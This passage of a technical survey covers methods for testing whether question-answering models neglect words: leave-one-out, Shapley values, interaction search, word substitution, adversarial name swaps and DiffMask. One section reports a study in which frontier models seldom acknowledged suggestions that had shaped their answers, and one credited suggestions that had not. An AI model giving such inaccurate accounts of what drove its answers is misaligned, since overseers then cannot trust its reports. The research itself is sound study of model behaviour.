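The method in the last column is the reverse of leave-one-out. It gives the model each text on its own and measures how likely the wrong answer is. It was the fastest method because its prompts were short. On MuSiQue it took 4 seconds per case, compared with 192 for leave-one-out and 456 for Shapley values.

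These tests are close to a worst case for leave-one-out, because one copy of the instruction can be enough to produce the wrong answer and removing one copy leaves four others. Trying each text alone has an advantage in these tests for the same reason. Wang and colleagues describe a question on which that method would do poorly. One text states that Alice is taller than Bob, another states that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model has to say whether Alice or Charlie is taller. Leave-one-out should do well here, since neither text supports the answer without the other.

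Shapley values can handle both situations. Wang and colleagues estimated them from only five or ten random orders, to keep the amount of computation close to that of their own method, so more orders might have made the estimates more precise. They also point out that averaging can dilute the score of a text that matters only in a few combinations. Their own method therefore averages only the largest changes, for example the top fifth. That makes sense for finding texts that had an influence, but an analyst looking for neglect needs the combinations in which an essential word has the least influence.

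When there is little duplication, leave-one-out can do as well as Shapley values. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Shapley Context Pruning*, using a small network they had trained to judge how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question. On HotpotQA, the chance of ranking a useful sentence above a useless one was 77.9% with leave-one-out and 78.4% with Shapley values. On MS MARCO, it was 77.26% and 77.29%. Leave-one-out was also faster, taking 0.8 seconds on HotpotQA, while Shapley values took 1.9.

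The difference appeared in an example constructed to contain duplicates. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences give the dose and two others name the person.

| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is now 8 mg | 0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg change | −0.1 | 0.5 |
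| The old 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The pharmacy holds at most 200 vials | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gave the four sentences that contain the answer roughly the same scores as the sentence about the pharmacy's stock. Only the sentence about the old rule, which had no duplicate, got a high score from both methods. This is a single example, and the scores come from the small network, not from a language model answering the question.

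Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams of AI agents answering medical questions, removing whole agents instead of words. In one example, three agents all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent's leave-one-out score is zero, but its Shapley value is 14/3, or about 4.7. When they duplicated every agent in a team of four, the rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values was 0.000. Without the duplicates it was 0.443, so the two methods often disagreed even without exact copies.

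Jiang and colleagues count any departure from the Shapley values as an error. That is reasonable if the aim is to share out credit fairly, but the zeros correctly show what would happen if one agent dropped out.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Shapley values are also a summary, reducing the 512 confidences for a nine-word question to nine numbers, so very different models can have the same values. Consider another invented model for the late-neglect question, with a confidence of 0.90 for the full version, 0.60 without the name, 0.98 without the phrase and 0.92 with neither. Its Shapley values are again 0.18 for the name and −0.20 for the phrase. But when the phrase is missing, the name raises this model's confidence by 0.06, whereas it lowered the earlier model's by 0.04.

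Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output for a baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

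SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, has both properties, and so do integrated gradients. Suppose someone uses such a method to find out how a model responds when one feature changes a little. For any two candidate behaviours, such as the output rising or staying flat, the theorem shows that the chances of recognising each one correctly add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

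For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both. This is possible because the scores also depend on the model's behaviour near the baseline, far from the actual input. Changing the model there can produce any score without affecting its behaviour near the input. The argument requires a class of models flexible enough to include these constructions, as neural networks generally are.

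A score of zero therefore does not show that a model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured result.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, LIME or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). It also does not cover leave-one-out, whose scores need not add up to the total. The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the proof does not apply directly to Shapley values for deleted words, but the invented example above shows that these values have a similar weakness.

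A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which features affected the output locally. The simpler methods sometimes did better on tabular data but were also close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it many times on inputs chosen to answer that question.

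A different theorem applies when features carry nearly the same information, so equally good models may rely on different ones. For example, one training run might produce a model that uses "Denver" and another a model that uses "Broncos". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and put every pair of features in order. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The theorem does not rule out an accurate account of one particular model.

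### Searching for interactions

Because the problem comes from interactions between words, some methods try to find those interactions directly. This is difficult because a text of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples to consider.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search manageable by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It hides many different combinations of words and records the model's output for each. It chooses the combinations using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX uses it to recover the list of words that interact. It then builds a simple formula from those interactions and uses the formula to predict the model's output for combinations it hasn't tried.

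In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". SPEX identifies the two words as a unit. On long inputs, its formula was up to 20% better than such methods at predicting the effect of hiding random parts. SPEX also finds negative interactions, which Kang and colleagues interpret as redundancy. For a picture of a dog playing with a basketball, parts of the dog interacted negatively because the model needed only some of them.

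In one of their cases, they gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, in which the runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people tied to the track. That word removes any reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. According to Shapley values, the two occurrences of "trolley" pushed it most strongly towards that answer. SPEX found an interaction between four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Together these words are typical of the original puzzle, so the model was probably responding to the familiar version and disregarding the change. The interaction helps explain the error by suggesting what the model relied on instead of "away", but an analyst would still need to change or remove "away" to establish that the model neglected it.

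SPEX can fail if a model depends on many interactions at once, and people may find long lists of interactions slow to interpret. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also criticises part of the evidence for SPEX. Kang and colleagues compared its results with sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for an answer, but the annotators hadn't indicated how those sentences work together. The agreement between SPEX and the annotators therefore doesn't confirm that SPEX finds the right combinations.

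It also needs many runs, roughly 38,000 for a 1,000-word input with Kang and colleagues' settings. A later version, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to reduce this number. For a nine-word question, trying all 512 versions takes less computation than either method.

### Choosing what to remove together

The main practical choices are to test pairs of words, treat groups of words as single units, or sample from the possible combinations. The table shows how many model runs different procedures need.

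| Procedure | 9 words | 20 words | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10 | 21 | 201 |
| Input reduction down to one | 45 | 210 | 20,100 |
| One at a time and every pair | 46 | 211 | 20,101 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 512 at most | 1,902 | 19,902 |
| Every combination | 512 | 1,048,576 | about 10⁶⁰ |

For a question of ordinary length, testing every pair of words takes about as much computation as input reduction and does not depend on removing words in the right order. It would distinguish model A from model B. But it might miss the late neglect, because "for the Super Bowl" is four words long and the model might keep responding to the name until all four were gone.

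Grouping words into natural units solves this and takes fewer runs. The Broncos question has five such units: "Where", "did", "the Broncos", "practice" and "for the Super Bowl". An analyst can try all 32 combinations of them in fewer runs than it takes to test every pair of single words. But a group can hide differences between its members. For instance, a model might respond to "Super" and ignore "Bowl", and the group's score would not reveal it.

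For long prompts, Wang and colleagues' method scores large groups of text first, as Liu and colleagues' shortcut does. It then repeatedly discards the groups with the lowest Shapley values and splits the rest in half, until single passages remain. This works better for finding texts that influenced the answer than for finding neglected ones, because it discards the groups that seem not to matter.

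As a compromise for texts of medium length, Naudot and colleagues propose computing Shapley values within a short window that slides along the text, leaving everything outside the window in place. A window of one word is the same as leave-one-out, and a window as long as the text gives full Shapley values. With a window of two words, "Denver" and "Broncos" would each score 0.15 in model A, assuming that neither interacts with its other neighbour. That is half the true value but enough to distinguish model A from model B. The calculation takes 20 runs for the ten-word question. The window must contain all the words that interact. To cover both "Broncos" and the whole of "for the Super Bowl", it would need to be six words long.

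When there are too many combinations to try, Shapley values can only be estimated by sampling, and accurate estimates take many runs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which calculates Shapley values for models that answer questions about images, notes that a single example can require thousands of runs. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error for values estimated from random orders. For a 20-word text and confidences between 0 and 1, it takes about 5,300 orders, or 100,000 runs, to guarantee with 95% probability that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. This bound covers the worst case, and far fewer runs are often enough in practice.

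Language models that sample their answers at random can give different results for the same prompt. Naudot and colleagues show that Shapley values may then no longer add up correctly. Storing the result for each combination of words and reusing it fixes this and reduces the number of runs, but it also makes the model look more consistent than it is.

If an analyst suspects that a model neglects a particular word, the most efficient approach, in keeping with Bilodeau and colleagues' advice, is to test only that word, in the full question and in each shorter version that still makes sense to a reader. In the Broncos question, a reader could do without "did" and "for the Super Bowl". Removing neither, either or both gives four versions. To test "Where", "Broncos" and "practice", the analyst can run each version complete and then without each of these words in turn, which takes 16 runs. Each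 word should have a clearly positive score in all four versions. In the late-neglect case, "Broncos" would fail this test in "Where did the Broncos practice?" If the question says "Denver Broncos", the analyst should remove both words together, because either could stand in for the other.

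## Replacing the word instead of deleting it

Deleting a word leaves a gap that the model may fill by guessing. Without "Broncos", "Stanford University" is still one of two possible answers, and a model may give it as the likelier one even if it would use a team's name when the question includes one. Current language models often guess like this without saying so. In *Wrong with Confidence*, when models answered a question that lacked its subject, only 5.7% of the answers stated the assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing.

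A substitution test replaces the word with another of the same kind that changes the right answer. For the Broncos question, the obvious substitute is "Panthers". The passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility, so "Stanford University" would become the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues give only deletions for this question, so finding out how DrQA would respond to the swap would take one more run.

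The swap also gives DrQA evidence for a different answer, which the deletion does not. Both edits turn off the word-matching feature for "Broncos", but the swap turns on the feature for "Panthers", which occurs in the sentence about San Jose State. If the model still answers "Stanford University", it has ignored that evidence.

The same passage allows a second swap, from "practice" to "stay", which gives four questions with four different answers:

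| Team in the question | "practice" | "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Broncos | Stanford University | Santa Clara Marriott |
| Panthers | San Jose State practice facility | San Jose Marriott |

A model that picks the place after "practiced at", regardless of the team in the question, would answer "Stanford University" to both questions about practice. A model that ignores the team can get at most two of the four questions right.

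### Four possible outcomes

Deleting the word can change the model's answer or leave it the same, and so can replacing it. In the table, a replacement counts as changing the answer only if the model switches to the new correct answer.

| Deletion | Substitution | What this suggests about the word |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model needs the word and responds to its meaning |
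| Answer changes | Answer stays | The model needs some word in that place but doesn't distinguish this one from the substitute |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | The model uses the word when it is there, and without it falls back on a guess or on other words |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The model probably neglects the word |

DrQA kept its answer when "Broncos" was missing, so it belongs in one of the last two rows. Leave-one-out can't distinguish these rows because the word scores close to zero in both, but the model ignores the word only in the last row.

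Even after a word is replaced, another word may still supply the old information. If the question contains "Denver Broncos", the analyst should replace the whole name with "Carolina Panthers", because a model that relies on "Denver" could reasonably keep its answer for "Denver Panthers".

If the answer changes to something other than the new right answer, the model responds to the word but hasn't shown that it understands it. The answer can also stay the same while the probabilities shift. Suppose a model considers Stanford nine times as likely as San Jose State when the question names the Broncos, and one and a half times as likely when it names the Panthers. The name affects the probabilities, but not enough to change the answer to San Jose State. Recording the probabilities of both the old and the new answer shows this shift.

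### Searching for swaps that fail

Welbl and colleagues used an automatic search to look for substitutions that would produce questions a person might ask. Mudrakarta and colleagues had replaced the subjects of questions with irrelevant words, and many of the resulting questions made no sense.

One kind of substitution replaced a name with another of the same type, so "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" became "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?" The other replaced a word with another of the same part of speech, such as "patronized" with "betrayed". The substitutes came from Wikipedia paragraphs, with an average of 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per part of speech.

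A swap counted as a success only if the model gave the original answer with a *higher* probability than before:

P(*y* | *x′*) > P(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the original answer, *x* the original question and *x′* the altered one. The swap of "Fort Caroline" for "Robert Oppenheimer" meets this condition, because it raised the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.99. The condition excludes cases where the model keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it.

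The search tries up to η randomly chosen substitutes at each step. If none succeeds, it keeps the five most promising questions and alters them again, for up to ρ steps. With η = 256 and ρ = 6, this can take 7,680 runs of the model for one question.

The main model was BERT Large, trained on SQuAD2.0. With a single step and η = 32, the search succeeded on 34% of questions using names and on more than 60% using parts of speech. Larger searches raised these figures to 54.7% and 95%. Against a model trained on the original SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions, the single-step name search succeeded on 70%. Welbl and colleagues caution that this result is hard to interpret because that model was never trained to handle unanswerable questions. Still, the drop from 70% to 34% suggests that such training helps.

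Not every successful swap is a fair test. Welbl and colleagues read 100 of each kind and sorted them:

| Altered question | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: needs a different answer or has none | 84% | 51% |
| Still has the same answer | 5% | 15% |
| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
| Ungrammatical | 6% | 10% |

Multiplying the success rates by the valid shares gives about 46% for names and 48% for parts of speech, so most of the apparent difference between the two methods comes from faulty questions. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the search stops at its first success and may miss a valid swap after finding a faulty one.

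These rates don't show how often an ordinary swap fails. Searching hundreds of names for the worst case makes the model look worse than trying one random name would. But the search excludes swaps that leave the answer unchanged and lower the model's confidence, which would count as failures in the table of four outcomes.

The vulnerable questions were already harder for the model, whose original confidence averaged 72.9% on them and 83.8% on the rest. Questions beginning with "what" made up 42.1% of the vulnerable questions and 56.4% of the others, perhaps because "what" indicates less about the type of answer than "where" or "who", so a model can't rely on the question word alone.

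Welbl and colleagues also tried swapping in entire questions from elsewhere in the dataset. This rarely worked, but one case was extreme. The model answered "Catholic orthodoxy" with a probability of 0.78 when asked what religion the Normans were. It gave the same answer with a probability of 0.84 when given the same passage and asked what type of proof system most commonly defines IP and AM, two terms from theoretical computer science.

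### Training a model to respond

Welbl and colleagues tested two defences, both of which add altered questions to the training data with "no answer" as the correct response. Data augmentation picks the substitute names at random, while adversarial training searches for names that fool the current model. The table shows the share of SQuAD2.0 questions on which the name search still succeeded after this training. For the last column, the researchers used names that had not appeared in the altered training questions.

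| Training | η = 32 | η = 64 | η = 128 | η = 256 | η = 256, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 54.7% | 51.7% |
| Data augmentation | 4.5% | 9.1% | 11.9% | 18.9% | 20.7% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 15.9% | 22.8% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

Both defences worked almost as well on new names, so the models had not just memorized the substitutes. The simpler defence did better, which Welbl and colleagues take as a hint that adversarial training overfits the model to the particular swaps it finds.

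Data augmentation hardly changed the overall F1 score, but F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while accuracy on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. The model had become more likely to predict that a question has no answer. A developer who wants it to switch from Stanford to San Jose State, rather than abstain, would also need training questions that still have answers after a word is swapped.

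In another experiment, closer to the Broncos case, Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT model on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. A model can answer such a question by finding the number and ignoring the rest of the question. They then tested the model on passages with several candidates, like the two practice sites in the Broncos passage. The last column shows results for a standard model whose training and test passages came from the same mixture.

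| Type of answer | Standard, F1 | With data augmentation, F1 | Standard, same mixture, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The gain is largest for numbers, at 10.9 points, but that is only about a third of what the model lost by training on one-candidate passages. With a different division of the same data, the gain was 10 points for numbers, 2.4 for dates and 0.3 for people, so the benefit looks reliable for numbers but less so for dates and people.

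### When a model depends too much on a name

A model can also make the opposite mistake and respond to a name when it shouldn't. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, renamed the person, organization or place that was the answer to a question. They changed the name throughout the passage, the question and the official answer, so a model that relies on the passage should point to the same spot as before.

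They took new names from other questions in the same test set, from databases of real names, or from random letters. These are the percentages of questions that BERT answered exactly right:

| Names | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 60.0 | 73.4 |
| From the same test set | 78.7 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| From databases | 78.8 | 54.9 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 49.5 | 25.4 |

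Replacing names lowered accuracy slightly on SQuAD and severely on TriviaQA, probably because of how the two datasets were built. SQuAD's annotators marked an answer in a paragraph they had read. TriviaQA's makers automatically matched questions with web pages that contain the answer, whether or not the page explains why it is right. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such pages learns to rely on what it knows about the names. Replacing place names lowered accuracy the most, from 76.4% to 40.1% on TriviaQA when the new names came from databases. Larger versions of the models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

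This makes a substitution test harder to interpret. If replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" changes a model's answer, the model may have followed the passage, or it may only associate the two names with different places. As a control, the analyst can change "Broncos" to an invented name, such as "Harriers", in both the question and the passage. The answer should still be "Stanford University". A model that changes its answer for "Panthers" and keeps it for "Harriers" has responded correctly to both edits.

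### Substitution tests on current models

Large language models add a difficulty, because they may know the facts in a passage before they read it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 100 Wikipedia introductions on well-known subjects and 12 questions about each. It used ten fictitious versions of every text, with the people, places, organizations, dates and numbers replaced by invented ones of the same type. Rules kept the texts sensible, for example by making parts add up to their totals and keeping events in order.

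All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, so its errors rose by a factor of 1.78. The largest drop, 15.7 points, came from a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required inference.

The models rarely made these mistakes by repeating memorized answers. On reasoning questions whose answer had changed, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the answer for the original text. So these models did respond to the new facts, even when they used them less accurately. But Tighidet and colleagues changed nearly every name and number at once, which makes the change obvious. We can infer little from their result about whether a model would respond to one changed word in an otherwise familiar question.

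That situation seems harder. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tests models on well-known elementary problems with one condition slightly changed, and finds that they tend to recite the solution to the familiar version. GPT-4o mini's wrong answer to the altered trolley problem looks like the same failure.

A more charitable explanation is that the model treats the altered word as a typo and answers the question the user probably meant. The researchers tested this by adding a statement that the problem was correct and an instruction to answer it exactly as written. Scores on the altered problems improved somewhat but stayed low, and scores on the originals generally fell. Treating the change as a typo therefore explains at most some of the failures. An analyst who swaps a word in a famous question should run it with and without such an instruction.

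A good test also needs an edit that shouldn't change the answer, because otherwise a model that changes its answer after any small edit would appear to be using the replaced word. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses two edits to mathematical problems that models could solve without writing out any reasoning. One edit changes a single number so that the old answer becomes wrong, and the researchers count how often the model still gives it. The other paraphrases the problem, which should leave the answer the same. For a similar purpose, *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 341 pairs of mathematical problems that differ only in the characters' names, and counts how often a model solves the original but fails on the renamed version.

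### Asking the model

It would be easier to ask a language model which words its answer depended on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report if their answer depended on a piece of information supplied with the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is X.

The researchers first determined whether the suggestion had affected the model's answer. They counted it as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in four tries without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave a different answer despite the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four tries without it. They then compared this result with a line at the end of the response where the model stated what it had relied on.

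Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged 10% of influential suggestions and GPT-6.1-sol 17%. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Training on the results of the removal test raised the score of one open model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86.

This is a deletion test and has the same limits as other deletion tests. Zhou and colleagues note that a suggestion can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway, in which case the test detects no influence. Their use of both correct and wrong suggestions partly makes up for this. A model that agrees with a correct suggestion may have already known the answer, but agreement with a wrong one is usually a sign that the suggestion influenced it. Like "Panthers" in the Broncos question, the wrong suggestion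 separates two explanations that predict the same answer in the original case.

Analysts can also ask a model to propose an edit that would change its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that models readily produce edits that work but are larger than necessary, and do much worse at finding small ones. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models are better at proposing edits that change their decisions. A prompt that guided models with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the answer. Analysts can use these proposals as substitutes and run each one to check its effect.

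### Choosing substitutes

The substitute should be of the same type as the original, so that the question still makes sense and calls for the same kind of answer. "Panthers" can replace "Broncos", but "childhood" can't. Length can matter too. The procedure in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), which replaces answers in passages, tries up to five times to find a name of the same type that is between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original.

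The analyst also needs to know the new right answer before running the model. The safest choice is a name from the same passage with an answer of its own, as the Panthers have. A name from elsewhere usually makes the question unanswerable, which is a fair test only if the model can say that there is no answer. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) mixed answerable and unanswerable questions when it swapped names in questions to systems that look up answers in a database of linked facts. In one set, 45.6% of the altered questions had no answer in the database. One system got 8.2% of all the altered questions right, but 14.1% of those that had an answer. Reporting the two groups separately keeps unanswerable questions from being counted as failures to find an answer.

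Swapping a name in a passage takes more care than swapping one in a question, because traces of the old name may remain. The procedure in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) corrects "a" and "an", removes shorter forms of the old answer, and skips passages where other traces are likely. Only 40.4% of the questions from one dataset and 66.0% from another had a swap that passed. The questions left after such filtering may not be typical, so an analyst should report how many were removed.

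A clumsy replacement can also make a model less likely to follow the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts earlier findings on two ways of contradicting what a model learned in training: replacing a name without adjusting the surrounding text, which signals to the model that something is wrong, and writing a fluent passage, which models followed 96% of the time. Partial replacement may be worse than complete replacement. In Tighidet and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards 50%, and partly recovered when they replaced all of them.

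If a language model may already know the answer, the analyst can also replace the facts. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes asking the same question about two copies of a passage that differ only in one fact, which is given a different invented value in each. For example, a current model might know where the Broncos practised before that Super Bowl. If one copy says "Velmore College" and the other says "Tarrin Park", the model has to read the passage to answer both correctly.

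One swap isn't enough, since any single name may have its own associations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which measures how well people can predict a model's answers to altered questions, reports that the result depends on how researchers alter the questions. An analyst can fix a number of substitutes in advance, perhaps five or ten, and report how many left the answer unchanged. Trying substitutes until one leaves the answer unchanged, as Welbl and colleagues did, is a good way to find a weakness but doesn't show how common it is.

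A person should also read the altered questions. Tighidet and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft their questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them. The whole job took about two hours per document, but reading five variants of a single question, like the one about the Broncos, takes a minute.

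## Is the model at fault, or the test?

Feng and colleagues blame the model for keeping its answer when "Broncos" is removed. Other researchers have proposed explanations that blame it less. The model may have used the name even though it could give the same answer without it. A question with a word missing may be so unlike the training data that the model's response means little. Or the remaining words may contain a clue that people overlook. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model.

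### Overconfidence

Feng and colleagues trace the behaviour to training, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer. Every question in the original SQuAD is complete, so training on it includes no examples where the model should have low confidence. They compare reduced inputs to the "rubbish examples" of image research, such as pictures of pure noise that a classifier labels with high confidence. The Broncos question is much closer to a normal input than noise is to a photograph, since removing a single word is enough to make it rubbish.

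One possible cause is overfitting. Late in training, networks can keep improving their training objective by making their probabilities more extreme, without getting more answers right. If that were the whole explanation, earlier versions of the model should behave better. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on DrQA after each pass through the training data, and the early versions gave similar results.

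Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, would not solve the problem either. It divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy across a whole dataset. This doesn't change which answer scores highest, so DrQA would still answer "Stanford University" with the team's name removed from the question.

Wallace and colleagues responded to the problem by replacing confidence with conformity. Feng and colleagues tried to correct the confidence itself. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected the shortest remnants, and trained the models further to maximize

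Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The first sum covers the ordinary examples *x* and rewards correct answers. The second covers the reduced inputs *x̃* and rewards entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model gives one answer all the probability and largest when it gives every answer the same probability. With two possible answers, a 90:10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and an even split has 0.69. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

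| Measure, before and after | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on full inputs | 77.41, 78.03 | 85.71, 85.72 | 61.61, 61.54 |
| Average words in reduced input | 2.27, 4.97 | 1.50, 2.20 | 2.30, 2.87 |
| Human score on reduced inputs | 31.72, 51.61 | 47.0, 48.9 | 40.60, 51.85 |
| People preferring reduced to random cut | 53.70%, 62.75% | 47.6%, 55.5% | 61.60%, 61.88% |

The human figures for SNLI are averages over its three classes. Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed. On SQuAD, the remnants more than doubled in length, and people's score on them rose by 20 points but stayed well below their score on full questions.

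Longer reduced inputs would help people even if the extra words were random, so comparing them with randomly shortened inputs of the same length is a useful control. On SQuAD and SNLI, people preferred the reduced version to the random one more often than before, though a sensible selection is also easier to recognise in five words than in two. On VQA the preference barely changed, so the extra length may explain most of the gain there.

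The individual examples are encouraging. After the extra training, the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence on the shortened question fell from 0.91 to 0.52. The question about whom the Broncos defeated in the AFC Championship game shrank to "Who the defeat the" before the training and "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game" afterward, which keeps the essential name of the game.

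As a control, Feng and colleagues repeated the training with randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the remnants, so the benefit seems to depend on the particular fragments that the model is wrongly confident about. Welbl and colleagues found the reverse for substituted names, where random choices made better training data than those found by a targeted search.

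These results are good evidence that training can reduce the fault without lowering accuracy on the same dataset. They are weaker evidence about leave-one-out, because the extra training used only the shortest remnants. Any benefit for a question that has lost just one word, such as "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", would have to carry over from training on much shorter remnants.

### Hindsight bias

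De Cao and colleagues argue that a model may use a word even if an analyst can delete it without changing the prediction. The analyst has to delete the word to learn that it wasn't needed, and the result of that test isn't available to the model when it processes the full input. They call the mistake of ignoring this difference hindsight bias.

They demonstrate it with a small network that receives a string of digits and two query digits, such as 8 and 1, and decides whether the string contains more 8s than 1s. It gets more than 99% of test cases right, so it must be counting both. For the string 8 8 8 1 3, a search for the smallest input that preserves the answer "yes" would end with a single 8, as if the network had ignored every other digit. Leave-one-out would be no more informative. The 8s still outnumber the 1s whichever digit the analyst deletes, so if the network is sure of its answers,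 every digit scores close to zero.

De Cao and colleagues' own method, DiffMask, tries to avoid this bias by basing its decisions on the model's internal state:

1. The model processes the full input, and DiffMask records its internal state at each layer.
2. At each layer, a small classifier uses the states so far to vote on whether to keep or mask each word. A single vote to mask is enough.
3. DiffMask replaces the masked words with a neutral vector, which it also learns, and runs the model again.
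4. Training adjusts the classifiers to mask as many words as possible while keeping the new output within a set distance of the original.

DiffMask trains its classifiers on a whole dataset. They then score each word in a new input by the probability that DiffMask keeps it, without trying any deletions on that input. A word therefore gets a low score only if the model's internal state already indicates that the word isn't needed.

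For the digit task, DiffMask kept every digit equally when it used only the input layer, where nothing yet shows which digits matter. One layer later, it kept all the 8s and 1s equally and dropped the rest. De Cao and colleagues could check the result for the internal layer because the network was small enough to inspect. The network first separates the query digits from the others, then counts. They measured how far each method's scores for the internal states were from this known answer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69. DiffMask scored 0.00, and both exact erasure and integrated gradients scored 0.27.

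They also applied DiffMask to the Broncos question, using BERT-Large in place of DrQA. Unlike Feng and colleagues, they let the search delete words from the passage. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input kept essentially only the answer and discarded the question. Deleting passage words doesn't work because a model that has to select a span from the passage can only select the answer once nothing else is left, as Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) point out in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*.

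DiffMask, by contrast, kept words from the question, the mentions of practice in both sentences, and all the places that could be answers. It could drop "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 of the network's 24 layers. BERT therefore seems to have kept several possible answers through more than half of its layers, which a search for the smallest sufficient input would not have revealed.

Across the SQuAD validation set, DiffMask usually kept proper nouns until after the 14th layer. This might mean that BERT uses names such as "Broncos" to identify what the question is about, but BERT may instead keep them as possible answers, since nouns and proper nouns account for 84% of SQuAD answers. The results also don't show whether DrQA, a different network, used "Broncos".

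In the digit task, a string reduced to a single 8 still has more 8s than 1s, so the network is right to keep its answer. But the Broncos question no longer has a single right answer once "Broncos" is removed. Hindsight bias can explain how a model that uses the name might give the same answer without it, but it doesn't justify a confidence of about 0.9.

### An unnatural input

A question with a word missing is out-of-distribution for a model trained on complete questions. Critics of deletion tests often say the tests therefore can't separate the effect of losing information from the effect of an unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument too weak. For a given trained model, they say, the change in words must have caused any change in confidence, because the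 analyst changed nothing else. A different model, trained on questions with missing words, might respond differently.

Their own objection is that people assume a score reflects what the model learned from its data. But when an input is of a kind missing from that data, the model's response depends heavily on its random starting values and on choices its designers made.

Suppose two networks learn to classify single words as positive or negative, and both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. To score the word, an analyst replaces it with a blank, which neither network has seen. The first network happens to give the blank a probability of 0.50 and the second 0.90. "Superb" then scores 0.45 in the first network and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about it.

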